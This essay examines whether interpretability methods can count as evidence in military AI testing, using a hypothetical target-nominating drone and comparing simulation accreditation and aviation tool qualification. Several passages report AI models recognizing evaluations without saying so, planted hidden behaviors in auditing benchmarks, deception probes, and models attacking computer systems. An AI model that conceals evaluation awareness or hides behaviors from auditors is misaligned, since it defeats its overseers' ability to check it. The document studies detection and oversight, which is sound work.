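For decades, AI researchers have told a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well on photographs its developers had held back from training, then failed on new ones. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Versions of the story differ on when it happened and which pictures were sunny, and nobody has produced a report of the experiment.

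The weather in the story is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that appears with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Mud under every tank would be another example.

In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1 percent of those from another. A network could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the picture. Knowing the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well on the combined images without examining the lungs. In three of five comparisons, the pneumonia networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on.

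The researchers could test with images from outside hospitals. A force that has filmed tanks only in mud may have no images of them on other terrain, and would have to find the cue some other way.

### Attribution maps

The simplest attribution map uses the same calculus as training, but the computer keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the score for a label, *S*, changes with each pixel, *x*. The slope ∂*S*/∂*x* is large where a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot.

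Such maps can look like random speckle, so researchers devised variants with a clearer picture. One multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness. Another, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x*₀, often a black image, and fades the real picture in, averaging the slopes along the way:

attribution = (*x* − *x*₀) × average of ∂*S*/∂*x* between *x*₀ and *x*

The attributions then add up to the difference between the two images' scores. But a pixel that is already black has *x* − *x*₀ = 0, so it gets no attribution, however the network uses it. An attribution map of a burned-out black tank could therefore leave out most of the tank.

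The clarity of a saliency map is also poor evidence that the map is right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back toward the input, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map stays the same after everything the network learned has been erased, it cannot show what the network had learned.

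Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, failed because its map of a bird did not change however much of the network the researchers randomized. Plain slopes passed, as did Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that contribute most in a late layer. Integrated gradients and the brightness method gave mixed results. The bird's outline remained visible, but randomization scrambled which pixels counted for or against the label.

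Three invented pixels show how an outline can survive:

| Pixel | Brightness | Slope, trained | Product, trained | Slope, random | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turret | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Mud | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Black sky | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

If the map shows only the size of each product, the turret is brightest and the sky is black in both cases, because the outline comes from the photograph.

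In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent. These networks could only guess on new images, yet several methods still produced plausible maps of handwritten digits. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. A drone manufacturer's map could therefore show a crisp turret even if the network had learned nothing.

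Researchers now run these tests routinely and have designed methods to pass them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed the brightness method so that randomizing the network removed much more of the original picture. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that pass the slopes back through the network unmodified do respond to randomization. The work closest to the drone is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which applied both tests to networks that locate and label objects. Designers can also build attribution into the network from the start. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built this way, and its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomized the network.

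Passing the test shows only that a map depends on what the network learned. To find out whether the drone's network relies on mud, a tester has to change the mud. Suppose replacing it with grass lowers the probability the network assigns to "armored vehicle" from 0.97 to 0.40, while replacing an equal area of ground elsewhere lowers it only to 0.95. The network then relied on the mud in that picture, since a similar edit elsewhere had little effect. The tester used the map to choose where to edit, but the map alone could not show that the network relied on mud, because bright pixels around a tank's tracks might reflect the mud or the tracks.

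DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded about a dozen teams to build systems that people could understand and trust to the right degree. Much of its testing measured how explanations affected users. Those effects matter for the drone's operator, who has to decide when to reject a nomination. But a false explanation can still satisfy an operator, as a turret-shaped map from an edge detector might. Later interpretability research has put more effort into checking explanations against the model itself.

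### Probes for internal concepts

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained on a network's activations. To check whether a layer of the drone's network contains information about mud, engineers could label 2,000 images as muddy or dry, record the layer's activations for each, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe labels 95 percent of new images correctly, the layer contains information about mud.

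The network may not use the information the probe finds. A vision network's layers carry a lot of information about the picture, including color, so the probe may be detecting mud just because it is brown. The engineers should train the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. If it also scores 93 percent there, the first result is weak evidence of what the network learned.

Training probes on arbitrary labels is another way to check their results. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang gave words arbitrary labels and trained probes to predict them from a language model's activations. Some probes learned these labels nearly as well as real parts of speech, so their high scores on grammar partly reflected their own ability to memorize. Simpler probes were less prone to memorizing.

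Neither check shows whether the information affects the network's answers. For that, engineers can remove it and let the network finish its calculation. If *u* is the direction in the activations that the probe uses for mud, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*

which leaves nothing along *u*. A large fall in the score for "armored vehicle" would support the claim that the network uses mud. If the score stays the same, the network may ignore mud, or it may hold the same information in another direction that the probe missed.

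Probes are practical monitors for language models because they reuse calculations the model already makes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says they need very little compute and suggests using them as a first layer of monitoring, followed by checks that need more. If a military planning assistant handled 100,000 requests a day and a probe flagged 1 percent, the slower checks would have to cover only 1,000 requests, but they would not catch any problem the probe had missed.

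Researchers have found serious conceptual problems with simple probes for deception, starting with the training examples. Engineers can tell a model to write false statements, but a probe trained on those statements may learn to detect falsehood, or obedience to an odd instruction, instead of deception. It could then miss a model that misleads someone with true statements.

### Features and circuits

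A probe finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. With decomposition methods, researchers try to list what a network represents without choosing the concepts in advance. They call a recurring pattern in the activations a feature. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that carries out a step of the calculation.

The obvious place to start is with single neurons, but early results discouraged this. One neuron in an image classifier responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads them over shared neurons. To undo this, researchers trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations as a sum of patterns:

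*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern appears. Training keeps the approximation close while forcing nearly all *f* values to zero for any one input, which makes each pattern more likely to have a single recognizable meaning.

The most direct test of how well features describe a language model is to replace its real activations with the approximation built from those features and let the model continue. If the features captured everything, its performance would not change. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He also pointed out that the usual way of reporting the damage hides its size, because a rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse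 for a language model than one from 4.5 to 5.0. What the features leave out is a serious gap for a safety reviewer, because rare behavior could depend on it.

A feature with a sensible label may have little effect on the model's answer. Researchers test this by switching the feature off or strengthening it and observing the model. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behavior. An auditor could use those connections to decide which features to test.

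The number of feature activations is another obstacle. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of them, many about matters such as syntax. If 100 features are active at each of 1,000 word fragments, an analyst has 100,000 activations to interpret. Der and colleagues tried averaging the model's internal activations over a whole turn of the conversation before decomposing them into features, which would leave 100 feature activations in this example.

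In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When another language model acted as judge, it picked the right turn from a set of ten 95 percent of the time using ordinary features and 74 percent of the time using averaged ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a full description of the turn in 77 percent of comparisons. Both scores measure how well the features describe the text, which is easier to check than whether the model used them.

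Recent results in vision networks are more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had made sense. He retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier confusion to design flaws and weak tools.

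Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. This would matter for the drone, because its small processor limits the size of its network. A single neuron might respond to every tracked vehicle with a boxy hull, including ambulances. Engineers who could see this would know which vehicles to test against each other.

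Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of the units he examined had one main job, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

A reply by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarizes further evidence from Goodfire. In one type of language model, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations increased the error by only 2.9 percent. The reply praises the work but notes that when companies don't publish their models' designs, nobody outside those companies knows whether it applies to those models. Armed forces buy such models. Even if every neuron had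 an accurate label, engineers would still have to work out what thousands of them do together when a drone's camera records a truck under a tarpaulin.

### Translating activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that puts a language model's activations into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study and trains them together. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations.

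This procedure does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code in which a word stood for something unrelated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three models they tried. The descriptions included facts about a user that the conversation only implied, such as an occupation.

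The method could help with models that behave differently when tested. When Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed cases where the model represented a situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its output. The researchers checked these cases with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

Those checks are necessary because a description can produce a good reconstruction even when part of it is false. Suppose a description of a planning assistant's activity reads "reviewing a convoy route during an exercise". If "during an exercise" were false, the second copy might still rebuild the activation quite well from "convoy route" alone. A tester could delete "during an exercise" and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse. The tester could also make the prompt more realistic and see whether the phrase disappears from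 the description and the plan changes.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler relative of this method. It uses the average effect of a layer's activations on later parts of the model to read out the concepts the layer represents. If someone asks the model for the capital of the country that developed the Leopard 2 tank, the readout might include "Germany" before the model outputs "Berlin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and largely discarding groups that gave poor readouts. Their version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

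These methods do not apply directly to the drone's original network because it cannot describe its activations in words. They are better suited to a commercial model that summarizes scouts' reports.

### Searching for hidden behavior

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's hidden behaviors to check an auditor's findings against. Researchers therefore plant a behavior in a model and have someone else look for it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models to audit, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviors, two ways of instilling them and two levels of adversarial training. An AI agent questions a model over many turns, using whatever tools the researchers allow, and then predicts what the hidden behavior is.

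The most successful investigators in that benchmark used tools that organize the questioning and rely only on the model's answers, so well-planned questions helped more than examining the model's internals. On a different auditing task, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents able to read activations as text outperformed the alternatives. Those agents could succeed without the model's training data, which is an advantage for a military that buys a model without receiving that data. Because the tasks and tools differ, the two results do not show which approach is better in general.

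An audit that finds a planted behavior has clearly worked, but one that finds nothing, like a red team's failed attack, is harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of hiding some dangerous behavior. If the auditor finds 80 percent of such behaviors and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit reduces the chance to

0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent

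If the auditor finds only 20 percent, the chance falls only to 8.2 percent. The benchmark can provide a detection rate for planted behaviors, but behaviors that arose by accident in training may be easier or harder to find, and nobody can measure their detection rate without already knowing of some.

### The state of the field in late 2026

Two leading company teams have given up fully explaining models as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could make progress on with partial understanding, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In a companion post, the team says interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". The team would therefore rather investigate why a model did one harmful thing than try to prove that the model is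 safe in general.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but it now gives more weight to safety work that could have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translation into text has gone better, and monitors that the company runs in production now rely on it. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

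Lindsey also explains why interpretability is needed more than before. Newer models can solve more of a problem without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Models have also misbehaved in real use, including by attacking computer systems, and investigators want to know why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's statement, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

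A review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considered how much this evidence supports a claim of safety. The company argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of the report's eight main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. The report rates some of these no higher than "somewhat unlikely", so they could justify "very unlikely" only in combination. They may also share a weakness. The company concedes that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, which could make both the assessment and past experience look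 better than they should.

The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

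Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk from earlier models was low, partly because those models could not do very much. That reason weakens as models improve, and a military cannot rely on it for long when buying a model for its abilities.

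## Would interpretability evidence fit existing frameworks or need new ones?

Existing military procedures can accommodate interpretability evidence of a possible problem, because testers can then check the problem by other means. They have no rules for a clean result, so if examining the drone's network reveals no sign that it relies on mud, neither the American nor the British rules specify how many flight trials that finding could replace.

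### Seven points of entry

The evidence could support a different claim at each step of the process.

| Step | Example of a claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The network may treat mud as a sign of armor, which endangers muddy ambulances | A duty to look |
| Level-of-rigor tasks | An examination of the parameters found no reliance on any of 20 listed cues | A definition of a completed examination |
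| Choice of test scenarios | Trucks in mud are more likely to fool the network than trucks on grass | In most cases, only access to the network |
| Safety case | The network's high test score did not depend on an accidental feature of the images | A way to weigh the claim against test results |
| Weapons review | The network confuses one type of ambulance with a troop carrier when it sees them from behind | Lawyers who can question the finding |
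| Retesting after an update | The new version relies on the same parts of a vehicle as the old one | A proven way to compare two networks |
| Accident investigation | The network labeled an ambulance a tank because of the mud on its sides | Recordings of what the network received |

Hazard analysis is the easiest place to start using interpretability evidence. MIL-STD-882E requires programs to identify hazards systematically but does not restrict where the ideas come from. An engineer could list muddy ambulances as a hazard because of an accident report, a hunch or an attribution map. A false lead takes a few hours to analyze, so the method that produced it need not be very reliable. However, a program can also comply without ever examining its network.

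Interpretability evidence fits the level-of-rigor tasks less well. The standard requires code analysis for the most critical software, but code analysis reveals little about a network's parameters. Interpretability methods are the nearest substitute, and the standard neither mentions nor excludes them. A contractor could therefore attach a few saliency maps and declare the task complete. The services could prevent this without revising the standard by adding completion criteria to *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide to the standard's tasks.

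Testers can already use interpretability evidence to choose scenarios. Under the Department of Defense guidebook on AI, information about how a model reaches its answers is expected to guide testing toward the cases where the model is likely to fail. If a saliency map highlights mud, for example, testers have a reason to park trucks in mud. If the network then misidentifies the trucks, the trial result is the evidence, so testers don't have to rely on the map.

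The guidebook also allows such findings in an "assurance package", a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. British contractors could include them in a safety case under Defence Standard 00-56. In the drone's safety case, the findings would help support the claim that the images represent the operating envelope, which a count of images supports only weakly. But neither text explains how a reviewer should weigh a reassuring map against a disappointing test score.

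A weapons review could also use interpretability findings, since the Red Cross guide advises reviewers to consider a weapon's accuracy and consult technical experts. A lawyer who learns that the network confuses two vehicles seen from behind can set a condition on the drone's use that an average error rate would not suggest. But a lawyer may be unable to tell a well-tested finding from one that only sounds plausible.

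Interpretability evidence can more easily justify extra tests after an update than justify skipping them. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI requires program managers to decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests of a fielded system. One trigger could be a rise in the network's reliance on the background. Evidence that the updated network still relies on turrets is a weaker reason to skip tests, because the old and new versions could still treat ambulances differently.

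Accident investigators can learn a lot without examining a network's internals. The guidebook describes an analysis of two accidents involving Cruise self-driving cars, in which one car dragged a pedestrian and another hit an articulated bus. It found failings in oversight, design, maintenance and testing, including road maps with the wrong number of lanes. Kapusta and colleagues point out that opacity makes failures harder to diagnose. Interpretability methods could help establish whether the fault lay in something that every drone shares.

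Investigators would need the recorded frames and the exact version of the network. They should also test their explanation, for example by editing the mud off the ambulance and running the frame through the network again, since a map will always highlight something. A House subcommittee's draft would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents, including events that could foreseeably cause unintended harm, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. Such reports would be of limited use for diagnosis if nobody kept the frames.

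### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that, from experience with similar networks, assessors put the chance that the drone's network relies on a spurious cue at 20 percent. They have a method that catches 90 percent of the networks that do and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of those that do not. Among 1,000 such networks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
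| Relies on a spurious cue | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A clean result lowers the chance from 20 percent to 20 ÷ 740, or about 2.7 percent. An alarm raises it to 180 ÷ 260, or about 69 percent. Because nearly a third of alarms are false, testers should respond to an alarm by testing the network on trucks parked in mud rather than rejecting it outright.

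If the method catches only half of the networks that rely on a cue, 100 of them get a clean result along with the same 720 sound ones. The remaining chance is then 100 ÷ 820, or about 12 percent. In general, if *s* is the chance before the examination, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

chance after a clean result = *s*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)]

The difference between 2.7 and 12 percent could decide whether the drone gets any flight trials. Suppose assessors are 80 percent confident that the network's wrong-target rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the possible cue is their only reason for doubt. Under conservative Bayesian inference, they would need 173 correct nominations to be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100. A clean result from the weaker method would reduce that number to 108. If the clean result came from the stronger method,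 they would need none, because their confidence would already be about 97 percent. Assessors who mistook the weaker method for the stronger one could therefore approve the drone without any trials.

Someone therefore has to measure how often an interpretability method detects cues planted in networks. Researchers can train some networks on images in which every tank stands on mud and others on images with varied ground. They confirm which networks rely on mud by editing it out of new images and checking whether the outputs change. Assessors who do not know which networks rely on mud then apply the method and record their conclusions.

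Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in this way to test attribution maps and two other types of explanation (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). All three types did poorly when the user did not already know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attribution methods also pointed to cues the networks were not using. A catch rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent look optimistic for methods like these.

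A small experiment also leaves the catch rate uncertain. If assessors catch 27 of 30 planted cues, the observed rate is 90 percent, but they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is above about 76 percent. At 76 percent, a clean result leaves about a 6 percent chance of a spurious cue. A weapons program can afford to train 30 small vision networks but not 30 large language models from scratch, so researchers usually add cues to existing language models, which may be less realistic.

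As with ordinary tests, repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose every version of the network relies on mud because the developers never fix the images and only retrain after each alarm. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of raising no alarm, the chance that at least one of five raises none is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Assessors therefore need to see the results for all five versions.

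### Conditions for accepting the evidence

An authority that wanted to let clean interpretability results replace some trials could set five conditions: a stated claim, known error rates, repeatable results, independent assessors and access to the model's parameters.

The claim that "the network looks at the vehicle" is too vague to test. A better claim is that replacing mud with grass lowers the score for "armored vehicle" by more than 0.05 in fewer than 1 in 100 images from the operating envelope. Developers should write the claim down before they run the interpretability method. Otherwise they can search the results for a claim that happens to be true.

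An interpretability method's error rates should come from tests on networks of similar design, and cues of a similar kind, to those being assessed. A method that reliably detects when a network relies on visible mud in an image may miss its reliance on a faint pattern left by one particular camera. An authority could accept that method for visible backgrounds only.

Repeatability is a problem for methods that involve chance. One method in the guidebook, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), can hide random parts of a picture, record how the network's score changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. For one picture of a tank, the formula might be

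score ≈ 0.30 + 0.25 × turret + 0.40 × mud + 0.02 × sky

where each word stands for 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The formula suggests that mud mattered more than the turret in that picture. A second run would hide different parts and might produce different numbers, so assessors need to know how much the numbers vary. A second team with the same files should reach the same conclusion.

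Independence matters because developers know which pictures produce good-looking maps. Under the manual, developers already don't see one set of test images. Testers could also withhold the pictures they use for interpretability and the networks that contain planted cues. The Pentagon's shortage of qualified staff makes this independence harder to achieve.

LIME needs only a network's inputs and outputs, but probes and feature methods need its activations, which usually means having the parameters. The guidebook warns that traditional data rights might not routinely give the government key information about a model. A company selling a commercial model may refuse to hand over the parameters and offer to run the examination itself. That would protect its secrets, but the examination would no longer be independent. As a compromise, government assessors could run their own methods on the company's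 computers.

The manual meets few of these conditions. It provides for access to the parameters but does not require anyone to measure a method's error rates. Even the manual's instruction to evaluate interpretability does not apply to a commercial language model.

### How the Pentagon accredits simulations

The Department of Defense already allows one kind of indirect evidence, results from models and simulations, to stand in for live tests. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines accreditation as the official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The records must identify the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria and the known limitations. Accreditation to predict a missile's flight path would not cover predicting how the missile's seeker responds to decoys.

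In a March 2016 memo quoted by Inside Defense, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, wrote that he needed "the same understanding of and confidence in" simulated data as any other test data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) replaced his memo with detailed rules, several of which would suit interpretability evidence:

| Rule for simulations | Equivalent for interpretability |
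|---|---|
| The operational test agency accredits simulations for operational tests | The developer does not decide whether its own explanation is good enough |
| The agency sets the acceptance criteria, including acceptable uncertainty, at the start | The agency sets the required catch rate before anyone examines the network |
| Nobody may validate a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it | Researchers who tuned a method on certain planted cues must measure it on others |
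| Reports estimate both random and systematic errors | Reports state which kinds of cue the method cannot see |

The last rule is particularly useful because more runs reduce random error but not systematic error. For example, an attribution method that gives black pixels no weight will miss a cue made of black pixels, however many pictures it is run on.

Some explanations may already fall under these rules. The instruction defines a model as a "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process", and the LIME formula is a mathematical representation of how the network responds to one picture. The manual applies to representations that supply results "in lieu of required live data", so a program would arguably need to have the formula accredited if it used it to avoid flight trials, but not if it used it only to choose them. The rules were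 probably not written with explanations in mind, so an authority would do better to settle the question in writing.

The comparison with simulation is weakest where testers check the evidence against reality. They can fly the drone and see whether a simulator predicted its path, but they cannot directly observe what a network relies on. Edited pictures and planted cues are the best substitutes, but they cover only cues that someone has thought of. The manual also allows the use of physical laws to extend a simulation to conditions without live data if the uncertainty is quantified, but no comparable law would let assessors extend a finding about mud to snow.

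For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E can waive the requirement that a simulation be accredited before the runs used in the evaluation. An equivalent waiver for interpretability would be hard to justify, because officials would not know how far to trust a result that showed no problems, yet would be relying on it.

### How aviation qualifies software tools

Civil aviation has a similar procedure for deciding when a software tool can replace other checks. DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to write and check that software. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the purpose of qualifying a tool as ensuring that it provides confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes it replaces.

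How strict the process is depends on how critical the software is and what the tool could do wrong. The levels run from 1, the strictest, to 5. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, sets out how engineers assign them. For the most critical software, they are:

| Use of the tool | Possible failure | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | It inserts an error | 1 |
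| It automates a check, and engineers use the results to drop other checks | It misses an error | 4 |
| It automates a check, and engineers keep the others | It misses an error | 5 |

If the drone program dropped flight trials because an interpretability tool found no reliance on mud, the tool would be at level 4 under these rules, or at level 5 if the program kept all its trials. *FTP 1055*, an informational paper on the standards, adds that a tool needs no qualification if engineers independently verify its output. This exemption would cover a finding of reliance on mud that testers check by parking trucks in mud, but not an unchecked finding of no reliance.

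A military authority could borrow this procedure. DO-330 is not specific to aircraft, and AdaCore, another toolmaker, says each field can define its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification. The European regulator, EASA, already recognizes DO-330 for airborne software in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

Tool qualification mainly establishes that a tool meets its own requirements. A program could calculate every number in an attribution map correctly and still provide no evidence about whether the network relies on mud. Guided backpropagation might have qualified on that basis, even though its maps barely changed when researchers randomized a network's learned weights.

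DO-178C has a related weakness. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written by two NASA researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard as an explicit argument. It reports that the standard's "warrants", the reasons a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, were difficult to discern. Engineers have used conventional software checks for decades and have some idea of what those checks can find. Interpretability methods have no such record in weapons programs, so a military that adopted the aviation procedure would also have to write down why each result supports the claim.

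In a NASA project, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated a way to avoid qualifying a complicated formal methods tool, which is software that proves properties of other software. The tool produces a proof certificate, a separate program checks the certificate, and engineers qualify only the checking program.

Interpretability could work in a similar way. Any tool, even an opaque language model, could suggest that the network relies on mud, and testers would then put their effort into a simple, well-checked experiment that replaces mud with grass. This works well for testing a specific suspicion, but no experiment of that kind can confirm that the network uses no spurious cues at all.

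### Is tested performance enough?

Some people think a weapon needs good test results and explanations add little. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. London argues that careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability can matter more than an explanation, because theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong. By this reasoning, a drone that almost never nominates a bus as a target in realistic trials should not fail verification because engineers cannot explain why.

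This is a strong argument for uses that resemble the trials. But a drug trial can recruit patients like those who will later take the drug, and headaches do not adapt to aspirin. An enemy, by contrast, will look for paint patterns that fool the drone, and the next war may be in a country with different mud. The drone program also cannot stage the 30,000 encounters with ambulances that its limit would require. Interpretability could help testers decide which few hundred to stage.

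London's standard should apply to interpretability methods as well. Until someone has measured how often a method is right, its scientific-sounding explanations are no better than an untested theory of how a drug works.

### Should militaries use interpretable models instead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for important decisions instead of opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation produced afterward cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for data organized into meaningful categories.

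A camera image has no such categories, but Rudin and colleagues have also built image classifiers that people can partly follow. One compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training images, and it identified birds and cars about as accurately as comparable opaque networks. A drone with such a network could show the operator that it nominated a vehicle because the hull resembled one in a training picture.

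The network may judge similarity differently from the operator. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) found that slight noise or ordinary image compression could change which parts this type of network treated as similar, even when people saw little difference. An operator might then see two matching hulls on the screen when the network had responded to compression artifacts. An interpretable design therefore needs the same tests with planted cues as any other source of explanations.

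A force could still reasonably require developers to try an interpretable network and report how it compares with the opaque one. If the interpretable network performed as well, the force would have little reason to choose the opaque one. If it nominated ambulances as targets twice as often, the force would have to weigh those extra errors against easier inspection.

### Does interpretability need its own standard?

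A busy program may never examine its network without a written requirement to do so. Nagy, the Navy engineer who wrote level-of-rigor tasks for AI, has been leading a joint effort to turn such tasks into standards. That effort covers AI-enabled systems in general, but the same reasoning supports a standard for interpretability. Such a standard would specify what contractors must deliver and give assessors grounds to reject maps that look good but don't meet it.

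A standard could lock in a method that later turns out not to work. One written in 2017 might have recommended guided backpropagation, a year before the randomization tests exposed its weakness. Standards can also take a long time to change. According to Holloway and Graydon, revision B of the aviation standard DO-178 came out in 1992, and the committee for revision C did not finish until November 2011.

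Aviation reduced this problem by separating objectives from techniques. DO-178C sets objectives meant to be independent of any technology, and separate supplements cover particular techniques. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, brought a type of evidence very different from testing into the existing framework.

Interpretability could enter military procedures in the same way. A supplement to the AI test manual or MIL-STD-882E could set the five conditions and let programs choose a method that meets them. Programs could use alarms immediately, but could not replace trials with clean results until someone had measured the method's catch rate. A supplement would be quicker to write than a complete standard and easier to revise when a method failed.

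### Can it serve as supporting evidence now?

The Pentagon's guidance already treats interpretability as supporting evidence. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation on the guidebook, states that visibility into a model "produces evidence that a system is sufficiently trustworthy for its intended use". Kapusta and colleagues regard explainability as one way to control risk because it can help users avoid some accidents. Using interpretability as supporting evidence requires no new rules, and it suits findings that lead to further tests.

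This evidence is less suitable for reassurance. Without agreement on how much it counts, a contractor can include the maps that show a clear turret and leave out the ones that show mud. Jordan and Sparrow's wording also implies that greater visibility will support trust, but a good examination should sometimes reduce it. They announced a second edition of the guidebook with new material on generative AI and risk management, which would be a good place to explain how to weigh such evidence.

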